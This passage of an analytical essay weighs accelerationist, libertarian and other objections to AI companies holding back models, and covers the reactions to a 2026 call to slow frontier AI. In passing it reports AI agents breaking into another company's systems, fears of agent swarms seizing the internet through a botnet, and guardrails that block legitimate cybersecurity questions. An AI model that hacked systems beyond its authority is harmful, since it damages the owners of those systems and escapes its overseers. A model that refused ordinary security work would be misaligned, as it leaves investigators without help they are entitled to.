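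Andreessen wants more people and longer lives, so an AI that wiped out humanity would be a catastrophe by his own standard. By the reasoning in the notes, the same outcome might even count as progress if the machines went on to build a grander civilization. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, a Techdirt essay from May 2025, accuses the movement of subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative that the movement presents as inevitable. Not every supporter goes as far as the notes do. The Independent quotes Verdon's line "Acceleration or death are the only two options", but adds that some people who use the label don't care for the theology.

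The notes also contain an argument that is kinder to a cautious company. Jezos and bayeslord appeal to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which they state as the claim that average fitness in a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. In the simplest case, where each type copies itself exactly and grows at a constant rate *w*, the average rate *w̄* obeys

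d*w̄*/d*t* = Var(*w*)

If every type grows at the same rate, the variance is zero and selection cannot improve anything. Jezos and bayeslord infer that markets need variety and that top-down control slows progress by suppressing it. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon gives the example of Covid policy, where American states tried different rules and could find out which worked, while China chose one policy for the whole country.

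This is an argument against uniformity. A law that slowed every developer would reduce variety, and so would a voluntary pact among all the leading companies, but one cautious company among several hasty ones increases it. By their own reasoning, Jezos and bayeslord should have welcomed Anthropic's decision about Mythos as an experiment, even if they expected it to fail.

### The enemies list and a milder reading

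Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has gone on for six decades, and he lists twelve names for it. A few refer to things governments do. The Sustainable Development Goals, for example, are United Nations targets, and the European Union has written the precautionary principle into its treaties. But "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" are largely things companies do voluntarily. A trust and safety team deals with fraud, harassment and other abuse on a company's service, and "risk management" fairly describes a scaling policy.

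Andreessen's other enemies include statism, central planning and regulatory capture, in which firms shape the regulations that cover them to their own advantage. So he objects to coercion as well, but he did not need to attack tech ethics to do so. Opposing regulation does not in itself give someone a reason to care whether a company employs an ethicist. Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". David Meyer (2023) rejects this claim in the title of his Fortune column, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer has a point about the attack on statism, but the attack on tech ethics is easier to describe as non-political, since it concerns what technologists should value.

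Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* offers a milder reading, in which Andreessen put "trust and safety" and the other terms in quotation marks to signal that companies and governments have taken fine ideas too far. His own firm has a written code of ethics, and he sat on the board of Meta, which had a large trust and safety workforce.

The code of ethics is weak evidence, because American securities rules require registered investment advisers such as Andreessen's firm to have one. Meta is somewhat better evidence, though he was only one of its directors. The quotation marks do support the milder reading of "trust and safety", but they don't support a milder reading of his views on AI. A few paragraphs later he writes "Our enemy is deceleration" without putting "deceleration" in quotation marks. Axios itself describes him as averse to regulation "whether official or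 informal", and a company's own safety rules could easily count as informal regulation.

What Andreessen writes about markets also supports the milder reading. He describes a sale as a meeting between a willing buyer and a willing seller, who both benefit "or the exchange doesn't happen". A company that does not want to sell Mythos is an unwilling seller. He also wants "the people with actual information" to make decisions, an idea he takes partly from Hayek. For a new AI model, those people are usually the engineers who tested it.

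Anthropic is free to keep Mythos to itself under Andreessen's account of markets, but it may be doing something terrible under his account of preventable deaths. He could hold both views if he thought Anthropic had a right to do wrong, in Waldron's sense, but he never addresses whether it does.

### Complaints about cautious companies

Accelerationists were more specific in the early 2023 conversation, held around the time Meta's LLaMA weights were leaked. According to *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon told developers to stop neutering their models and called for an end to regulating who can do what. Andreessen complained that worry about extinction was spreading through the big AI companies and that they were moving aggressively to lock down their systems. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, was delighted by the leak and thought that keeping large models out of the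 open had probably set them back several years.

Accelerationists' dislike of "top-down control" extends to private employers. Verdon traced e/acc to talented engineers who felt crushed by bureaucracy at large technology companies, and he advised them to quit and start a company. An engineer who can quit is not being coerced, so the complaint is about how companies use their freedom.

In the conversation, bayeslord argued that withholding models was dangerous. If a few powerful systems sit behind company interfaces while everyone else's technology stays weak, a criminal who manages to build such a system has a great deal to gain. Bayeslord would rather release capabilities widely as they arrive, so that all of society adapts together.

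This is a serious challenge to a company that withholds a model like Mythos, because software may keep many vulnerabilities if its owners cannot test it with such a model. But the argument depends on defenders adapting at least as fast as attackers. The model will find vulnerabilities for anyone who uses it, and a hospital may need months to patch its systems. A company could let defenders adapt more safely by giving them the model first, but it would have to withhold the model from everyone else in the meantime.

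### Older arguments for speed

According to an essay in e-flux, the British philosopher Nick Land was the central figure in the revival of accelerationist ideas in the early 2000s. The term "accelerationism" comes from a critic, Benjamin Noys, who applied it to earlier thinkers who wanted to break through the limits of capitalism by turning it against itself. Andreessen borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but changed its meaning. In 2023, he and Masad explained that in Land's view the machine has its own goals, nobody can stop it, and humanity may end up as its slave. In the manifesto, Andreessen writes instead that the machine "works for us".

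Land's version of accelerationism poorly supports the claim that restraint is wrong. If nobody can stop technological acceleration, a company that tries wastes its effort, but its delay does not deprive anyone of a cure.

Max More, a philosopher and leading figure among the transhumanists known as extropians, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an answer to the precautionary principle. Under his principle, people who want to restrict a technology should count the benefits they would prevent as well as the harms, and keep any restriction in proportion to the likely danger. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter of e/acc who calls himself a "radical libertarian at heart" says that e/acc is really about everything people used to discuss on the extropian mailing lists.

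Max More's main aim was to protect people's freedom to innovate, which puts him close to Thierer. But a company that holds back its own model doesn't take away anyone's freedom to innovate. It could honestly count the benefits people would miss, as More advises, and still decide to wait.

Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipińska went further in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They treat technological risk-taking, including experiments on human nature, as close to a duty, and they would let the state encourage it. A person can therefore dislike restraint without sharing the libertarian's dislike of government.

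### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay called "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). He mostly accepts the premise that growth is good. In *d/acc* (2025), written a year later, he says that delaying technology and economic growth does harm that is "hard to overstate". But he wants to choose which technologies to speed up. The "d" in d/acc stands for several words, chiefly "defensive" and "decentralized". Buterin would speed up tools that help people protect themselves, such as air filters and open-source vaccines, without giving central authorities more power.

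Buterin explains the position by removing one part at a time. If people speed everything up without favouring defence, they live under constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and never leaves. If they favour defence but let a central authority run it, the authority may itself be the source of the danger. If they favour defence but try to slow technology down in general, whoever cheats will get ahead. Buterin admits that slowing down can work for a while, citing nuclear non-proliferation, but he doesn't think it can last forever.

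For an AI company, this is advice about what to build and whom to give it to first. If a developer let people who patch software use its hacking model before selling it more widely, it would be restraining itself and strengthening defence. Buterin might still object that one company was deciding who got the model.

Verdon does not seem to have moved toward this view. The summary of his 2026 debate with Buterin, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, still describes e/acc as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible. Andreessen's firm, a16z, also stands by its older material. On 1 January 2026 it reissued an October 2023 conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen discuss the manifesto. In April it reposted the debate as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, on a page that also listed an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

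Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might be only about six years away, someone would have to slow the dangerous work down as well as build defences. Some accelerationists have since accepted a version of this, including the writer Venkatesh Rao, who made an accelerationist case for pacing. Buterin himself is wary of regulation. California's failed bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, a measure he thinks was already becoming outdated because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained a leading model for $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

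His first choice is legal liability. He would start with the people who use AI and extend liability to the companies that offer or build it, because many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. He also suggests holding owners liable for any equipment of theirs that an AI hacks, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them running unless three major international bodies sign off every week. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one company or country.

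This "soft pause" would be coercive and far more drastic than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has done voluntarily. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delay does serious harm, but he can still support the pause because he doesn't think delay is always a mistake. He writes that at a critical moment, a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

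## Two questions that separate the objections

Buterin thinks delay does serious harm, but he would still let governments impose one in an emergency. What a person thinks of delay is therefore a poor guide to what he thinks of coercion. His opinion of AI regulation isn't a much better guide, because a libertarian and an accelerationist can oppose the same bill for different reasons. Two questions about a company that is holding back a model do more to separate them:

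1. Is it wrong for the company to hold the model back unprompted, with no law behind the decision?
2. Is it wrong for the state to force the company to drop that restraint?

Most of the proposals are for laws that slow companies down. These laws combine coercion with restraint, so people who object to either will oppose them. Asking about a state that speeds a company up helps separate the two objections. If the state orders a company to release a model, it uses coercion to end restraint, and a critic has to decide which of the two he minds more.

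"Wrong" here means wrong because of what the decision does to other people. A critic whose only objection is that waiting will lose the company money should answer no to the first question.

| Wrong to hold the model back? | Wrong to force its release? | What the critic believes |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Pure anti-coercion view: the company may do as it likes with its own model |
| Yes | No | Pure anti-restraint view: the model should come out, and force is an acceptable means |
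| Yes | Yes | Restraint is a mistake that the company is entitled to make |
| No | No | The state should decide, or the critic's real objection is to something else |

A person can coherently answer yes to both questions, as Waldron's right to do wrong suggests. Rothbard gives the example, in Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, of a town's only doctor refusing to treat anybody during an epidemic. He allows that people may criticize the doctor morally, but he thinks forcing the doctor to work would be enslavement.

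Andreessen probably belongs with Rothbard's townspeople. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he calls developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation", which implies that a company can do wrong by waiting. But his later manifesto borrows the economist David Friedman's idea that people do things for others only out of love, for money or under force. He writes that love doesn't scale and that "the force experiment has been run and found wanting". Only his remark about murder, read literally, would commit him to forcing a company to release its AI.

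The political scientist Dave Karpf would probably answer no to both questions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that a race among unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. He would hardly object if a company waited, but he would want public authorities to make the decision. He doesn't discuss orders to release a model, so we can only guess his answer to the second question. Someone who thinks a government may requisition a model in an emergency, as it requisitions ships in wartime, would also answer no to both.

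### A delay of 90 days

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and releases it on 30 May, after 90 days of extra safety tests. The developer may have chosen to wait, agreed with its rivals that they would all wait, given in to an official's private threat of export controls, or obeyed a statute. Suppose instead that the developer wants to wait until 30 May but the government wants the model released on 1 March. The government could order the earlier release or pay the developer for it.

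| What happens | Anti-coercion verdict | Anti-restraint verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides to wait | Not wrong: it has used its own property and forced nobody | Wrong: people go without the model for 90 days |
| It agrees with its rivals that all will wait | Not wrong: every party consented | Wrong, and worse: no rival fills the gap |
| An official privately threatens it | Wrong: a threat of force counts as force | Wrong: people lose the same 90 days |
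| A statute makes it wait | Wrong, unless the danger is great enough to justify force | Wrong: people lose the same 90 days, whichever developer they use |
| The state orders it to release on 1 March | Wrong: the state is forcing an owner to give up what is his | Not wrong: nobody has to wait |
| The state pays it to release on 1 March | Not wrong towards the developer, though perhaps towards taxpayers | Not wrong: nobody has to wait |

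The anti-restraint verdicts depend on the assumption that the delay would lead to more deaths than the tests would prevent. The two objections lead to the same verdicts on the threat and the statute, but to different verdicts on the developer's own decision, the pact and the order to release.

Rothbard would defend the pact. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* (Mises Institute), he imagines a cartel of coffee growers who cut their harvest from 100 million pounds a year to 60 million. He sees no essential difference between a cartel and a partnership or merger, since in each case owners agree to pool what they own. If five developers could merge and release a single model on 30 May, they are also free to agree that each will wait until then.

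Rothbard even denies that the growers restrict production. He argues that the land and labour they no longer need go into rubber or jungle guiding, and that anyone who thinks there is too little coffee can grow some. This argument is weaker when applied to the developers. Rothbard trusts the growers' decision because they are pursuing profit, which he takes as a sign of what consumers want, whereas developers who wait for safety reasons are probably giving up revenue. Training a frontier model also costs much more than growing coffee, so it is harder for someone who objects to the delay to build one.

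Other defenders of free markets are less tolerant of cartels. In *Competition and Cartels*, Epstein describes a minimal approach, in which courts refuse to enforce the agreement and new competitors may enter, so the cartel eventually collapses. A more aggressive approach adds civil and criminal penalties. Under the minimal approach, neither the developer that broke the pact in April nor those that kept it would face legal consequences.

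Antitrust law could already make such a pact risky. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Amodei has asked for antitrust waivers, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the companies can start work without one. A strict libertarian should support a waiver even if he thinks the pact is foolish, because the waiver removes a threat of force.

The official's threat is an easy case when he mentions export controls. It is harder if he says only that the developer will lose a government contract. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry by Kiener, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Both definitions need a baseline, and Nozick, in a 1969 article that Kiener discusses, considered two: what would normally happen and what morality requires. If the government normally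 renews the contract, the official is proposing to leave the developer worse off than it would normally be. But if nobody owes the developer a contract, he is not proposing to take away anything it has a right to.

When the baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The developer would prefer the contract to be renewed, so on Nozick's account the official is threatening the developer. Rothbard would have trouble agreeing, because he insists that refusing to make an exchange is never coercion. He could separately object that the government was spending taxpayers' money.

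The developer might also have planned to wait anyway. Kiener reports that most theorists think a threat counts as coercion only if it works. On that view, the official has not coerced a developer that ignores his call and waits for its own reasons. A libertarian could still object to the call, but not to the delay.

Someone who supports the statute might deny that it coerces the developer. On what philosophers call a moralised view, only an illegitimate proposal can coerce, so a justified law does not. Kiener gives a counterexample from the other side of the debate, in which a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, even though the officer is entitled to make the threat. It is clearer to admit that the statute coerces and then argue about whether the danger justifies it.

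The order to release divides the accelerationists. Anyone who cares only about the people waiting for the model should welcome it. But Jezos and bayeslord also object to top-down control. They argue that officials who intervene in a complex system rely on crude models of what will follow, and that information decays on its way up a hierarchy. An official who orders the release in March understands the economy no better than one who forbids it. Jezos and bayeslord therefore have a reason to oppose the order even though they would like the result. Their reason is weaker than the libertarian's because it no longer applies if the officials do understand the effects of their order.

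If the government offers the developer $50 million to release the model in March, the developer can refuse and be no worse off, so the payment is ordinarily an offer. Some philosophers think offers can coerce too. According to Kiener, David Zimmerman thought they do when the person making the offer is actively keeping the recipient from something better. For example, the government might bar the developer from selling abroad and then offer it money to make up the loss. Rothbard would object to any subsidy because he regards the taxation that pays for it as aggression, though against the taxpayers rather than the developer.

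### Objections to something else

David Sacks has made at least three complaints about AI safety proposals that depend on neither objection. He has said that fears about AI go far beyond the evidence, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and warned that China will win if America makes developers queue for tests. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring and very partisan account, quotes all three. Each can sound like an objection to coercion or to restraint, and we can test whether it is one by asking if the complaint would still apply were the fact it depends on different.

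If the danger is imaginary, the developer's tests make people lose 90 days of benefits for nothing, which sounds like an objection to restraint. A statute requiring the tests would also punish a developer for something harmless, which sounds like an objection to coercion. In the boldest version of this complaint, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control, and says it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". He also asks what evidence would ever prove the fear wrong. His claim about control looks weaker since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026. But even if he is right about the danger, we can imagine the developer's tests finding a serious flaw. Someone who was complaining only about imaginary dangers should then accept the wait, and possibly a state requirement to wait, but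 a strict follower of Rothbard would still oppose the statute.

The complaint about commercial advantage is older than AI. Economists describe some campaigns for regulation as coalitions of "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the believers who wanted to ban alcohol and the criminals who got rich selling it illegally. Andreessen casts AI executives as the bootleggers, because regulation could protect them from start-ups. He thinks bootleggers usually win. In his view, a reform after the 2008 financial crisis was meant to break up the big banks, but they turned it to their advantage.

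Karpf wants more regulation, although this objection sounds libertarian because it is about the state. He also distrusts Amodei's interest in the matter, pointing out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, but distrusting a law's author is compatible with supporting regulation.

The same suspicion can also look like an objection to restraint, when a critic says a company calls its model too dangerous to release in order to make it sound impressive. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that all such stories are false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. He adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

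This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it does not show that a particular law would be harmless to competition. Andreessen had already allowed that the Baptists might be sincere, and even right, and still serve as cover for the bootleggers. He also concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough. Regulatory capture is a strange charge against a developer that waits alone, since waiting gives its rivals 90 days to catch up. The charge is much more plausible against a pact or a statute.

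The argument about competing with a rival country persuades many people who have no view on libertarian or accelerationist philosophy. Fortune (2023) quotes Andreessen on how conversations about AI policy in Washington turn, once China comes up, to how "we need to beat the Chinese". The argument resembles the objection to restraint because it favours speed, and the objection to coercion because its usual target is American regulation.

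To tell them apart, suppose that China's developers also wait until 30 May. That removes the worry about losing a race, but patients still wait 90 days for any benefit the model could bring them, and the developer still faces the threat of the statute's penalties. The rivalry argument is also compatible with much restraint and coercion. If the developer gave the model to the American armed forces on 1 March and kept it from everyone else, the country would have its advantage while the public waited. Someone who thinks the race matters enough might even want the state to force the developer to do this.

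Critics often mix these complaints in a single passage. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a newsletter attack on Amodei's proposal, says that economic abundance, American sovereignty and the freedom to build without permission are at stake, and that he wants a cartel. Economic abundance is a reason to object to restraint, and the freedom to build without permission is a reason to object to coercion. The sovereignty complaint is about a foreign rival, and the cartel complaint is about a commercial motive. A reader who agreed with all four would still not know what to think of a developer that chose on its own to wait until 30 May.

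### Arguments and motives

The answers to the two questions show what an argument implies, but not why someone is making it. The quarrel over AI safety in September 2026 was partly about who was paying whom. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes critics who trace the funding of safety campaigns and conclude that the concerns are not grounded in reality. He replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting that story for "less-than-pure" reasons. Even if both accusations were true, a statute that made the developer wait 90 days would be just as coercive. A lobbyist who knows that attacking a cautious company would be unpopular can also answer the two questions insincerely.

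The answers also depend on how long the delay is and what the model can do. A person may have no objection to 90 days of testing but strongly object to ten years, or accept delay for a model that is good at hacking but not for one that is good at finding drugs. It is better to ask about a particular delay than about restraint in general.

Since one person may have several arguments, the questions work best when applied to each argument separately. Andreessen objects to force, argues that delay will kill people, doubts the danger, suspects the "bootleggers" who would profit from regulation, and worries about China. Answering one of these arguments may not change his conclusion. Similarly, if someone convinced Sacks that a testing agency would not increase Anthropic's profits, he would still object to the wait for approval and worry about China.

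## How critics responded to the call for a voluntary slowdown in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Many opponents of AI regulation replied within days, and their replies are some evidence on the first question, whether a company does wrong by holding back unprompted. The evidence is hard to interpret because Amodei also asked for inspectors, agreements between rivals, new laws and diplomacy with China, and a critic could dislike the whole package because of any one of these.

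*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because companies now use AI to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

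He also accepts part of the accelerationists' case. He writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", and that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, just as they could not learn much about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers Robin Hanson's point that people learn to control things by working with examples, since researchers would keep their current models and continue training new ones.

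### Which parts of the plan are voluntary

Amodei sets out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What companies would do by choice | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators: outsiders with the access of an employee check a company's safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic commits to this at once; OpenAI says it will do the same | Require it of the other frontier companies |
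| Democratic coordination: frontier companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | Agree with one another | Mediate, or waive antitrust law, where an agreement might otherwise be illegal |
| Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Nothing in particular | Negotiate the agreements and verify that everyone keeps them |

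The one step that Anthropic took on its own, embedded evaluators, does not slow development. The evaluators check whether a company keeps its promises, and a company could let them in and keep training at full speed. The slowdown would come from agreements between rival companies. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that rivals might agree on checkpoints, where a model that can break into software at a certain rate would have to pass certain alignment tests before its developer went further. They might also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

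According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement between governments is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a limit on the overall rate of AI development hardest of all.

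In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", because it covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily. So critics who described him as asking for regulation were right, although he began with a voluntary commitment.

### David Sacks and the offer of a bargain

Sacks came closest to answering the first question. According to Asianet Newsable, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow their own development if their unreleased models are genuinely dangerous. He told them that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was to agree not to build it. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that demanding their preferred regulations in return would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system". He objects to companies offering restraint in exchange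 for a law, but he evidently doesn't think it is wrong for them to slow down.

Others largely agreed. According to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, PYMNTS chief executive Karen Webster believes that the companies already have the money and knowledge to govern their own models, and that hurried rules would favour the leaders. Chris Selland, who lectures on entrepreneurship, told PYMNTS that the alarm about recursive self-improvement contains "a significant amount of hyperbole". Yet he also said that if the companies really believe they should slow down, they are obliged to. That goes further than the anti-coercion objection, which only permits a company to slow down if it likes.

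Sacks's advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because a company that stops by itself loses ground to the others. *La paradoja de frenar la IA* ("The paradox of slowing AI down"), a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, points out that Anthropic can't slow down while OpenAI advances, and OpenAI can't while Google does. All of them might prefer a slower race and still not want to be first to slow down. Two days after Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, he announced the next four versions of his own company's model. If the companies took Sacks literally and agreed with each other to stop, they would avoid this problem but might break antitrust law.

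### President Trump and the race with China

Trump rejected the call because he thinks the United States would lose its lead over China by slowing down. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he said "Whoever wins AI, wins," called fear of AI a "hoax," and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

His argument about China does apply to voluntary restraint, because China would gain on Anthropic whether the company chose to slow down or Congress ordered it to. The argument would no longer apply if Chinese developers slowed down too. Minyang Jiang, an executive at the lending company Credibly, made the commercial version of his argument when she told PYMNTS that pulling back would give an advantage to whoever keeps going.

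The New Indian Express describes a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, that models such a race between two players. The outcome depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how much both would lose if AI escaped control, and how sure they are that there is a prize. With different values, both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader may pause while the other races to catch up. In this model, the belief that the winner takes everything narrows the range of cases in which an agreement makes sense more than any other belief does. Trump's remark expresses that belief, so anyone who shares it will probably not think a pact with China is worth attempting.

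Amodei disputes how much the country would lose by slowing down. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He would also try to widen the American lead by restricting China's access to chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A speed limit would also be difficult to verify. The New Indian Express notes that the missile treaties Amodei cites as a precedent limited things a satellite can count, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering ordinary questions.

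### The charge that the plan is a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". He objected that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the limits for everyone while protected by an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those labs, so he has an interest in the matter too.

Gomez's complaint would not apply to a single company that slowed down without consulting its rivals. It also isn't an objection to coercion, because he wants the government to keep threatening companies with penalties under antitrust law. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies.

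Antitrust law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal without looking at their effects, including price fixing and agreements among competitors simply to restrict output. Holland & Knight warn that a court could put a pacing agreement in this category, and that a safety justification would then probably not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding on public safety grounds.

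According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. This difference may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about needing a waiver. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says that the three companies need no waiver for their current talks. Those talks appear to be about cooperating on safety, while Anthropic's Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, but a bill limited to sharing information would not obviously protect an agreement to slow down.

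Fear of an antitrust suit may keep companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they would win in court. An article in Lawfare, written before Amodei's essay, argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages cooperation on safety. It quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company with that policy slows down only if its rivals do, so doubts about whether they may lawfully agree could stop it from ever slowing down.

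### Why libertarians divide over such a pact

A libertarian who follows Rothbard sees the pact as a contract among owners and the waiver as the removal of a threat. Other libertarians can see the waiver as a privilege, because the state would still decide who may agree with whom. The "narrow waiver", a phrase The American Conservative quotes from Amodei's essay, would exempt certain conversations between AI companies and leave antitrust penalties in place for other businesses. Someone who wants to repeal antitrust law altogether might accept the waiver as a start or refuse to support an exemption that only well-connected firms can get.

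Critics can also disagree about what the companies will ask for next. A pact to slow down would be as fragile as any other cartel, since a company that ignored it could take the lead. Regulation that also binds unwilling companies would remove that weakness, and it is the part of Amodei's plan that most resembles a cartel seeking the state's protection.

The American Conservative gives two historical precedents. During the Great Depression, General Electric president Gerard Swope proposed trade associations that would keep prices high with the government's help, and his plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency. Earlier, railway companies had lobbied for a rule requiring them all to publish their rates, so that no cartel member could secretly offer discounts. The magazine compares this rule to Amodei's evaluators, who would let each company know that the others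 were keeping their word.

The comparison fairly describes how the companies could enforce a pact, but it is weaker evidence of what they want, because the railways were protecting their prices and the evaluators would be checking safety practices. The magazine also says onerous regulations would "strangle new companies in the cradle", but rules that cover only frontier companies would not affect most start-ups. A growing company would face the burden later, as it approached the frontier and had to meet standards that its larger rivals had helped to write.

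A follower of Rothbard can therefore accept the pact, welcome the waiver and oppose the regulation. Someone who distrusts big business may oppose all three. Both could tell a journalist that they opposed Amodei's plan.

### Doubts about the companies' motives

Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, asked people to "understand how self-serving it is". According to Asianet Newsable, he argued that slowing development benefits the companies already in the lead, and that talk of danger could be useful "hype & puffery" before those companies sell shares to the public.

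Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made a related accusation the week before the essay came out. He said AI companies were emphasising security because they planned to sell security products, and asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" He had not yet responded to the essay when The Indian Express collected reactions to it, so his remark is not evidence of what he thinks about the companies slowing down.

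Maya Mikhailov, the head of the AI company Savvi AI, suggested to PYMNTS that a slowdown would save money. Training a new model costs billions of dollars, and most business customers don't use the newest models. The American Conservative adds that AI companies are "not exactly profitable" and could cut their spending if they no longer feared being overtaken. That description may fit OpenAI, whose losses the magazine says were growing, but Karpf, who is critical of Amodei, says Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row.

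If Mikhailov is right about the savings, a company could get them by slowing down alone, but Burry's accusation makes sense only if rivals slow down too. Neither critic shows that a delay would hurt anyone, and a company that slows down for selfish reasons may still find a dangerous flaw if it tests its models for longer.

The Washington Free Beacon's nomination of Amodei as the country's most annoying CEO is harder to classify because it is a judgment of him, which someone could share whether they supported or opposed any particular delay.

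### Complaints about delay itself

A few critics made arguments that would also count against a company slowing down alone. Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) tells readers to question a plan that would "deliberately slow a consequential technology". It also cites a case of purely voluntary restraint from 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI and the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model over concerns about fake news, impersonation and spam. The article says that the model, which now looks primitive, "didn't destroy civilization".

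Blaze Media uses the GPT-2 example, which sounds like an objection to restraint, mainly to argue that Amodei's warnings are unreliable. Its conclusion is about governments. It wants safer systems "without letting governments dictate how fast innovators can work", and it worries that an international agreement could bring in foreign limits on speech. A reader could agree with nearly all of this and still not object to what OpenAI did in 2019. The example is also a weak guide to the present, because being wrong about a model that wrote fake news is little evidence of being wrong about one whose successors have already broken into another company's computers.

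The El Espectador column comes closer to Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths. It argues that damage done by AI makes headlines, while nobody reports on the patients who wait three more years for a medicine. It mentions Anthropic's partnership with the drug company Novo Nordisk as one source of benefits that a slower pace might postpone. It concludes that prudence is different from slowness and that the most prudent choice is sometimes to keep going.

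The patients would wait just as long for the medicine if the company had chosen the delay itself. Even so, the columnist blames regulation for the late medicine, and he also discusses how regulation keeps out new companies. He accepts that some dangers justify controls and tests before release. He seems to object to slowing down by default, but not to holding back a model with a known problem.

In its criticism of the cartel, The American Conservative makes a sharper complaint about voluntary restraint, saying that Anthropic wants other people to put down their weapons while it "keeps its own pointed at you". After Hugging Face was attacked, the company tried to work out what had happened but could not use Claude Opus or Fable, because Anthropic's guardrails restrict questions about cybersecurity. It instead used GLM, an open Chinese model without such guardrails.

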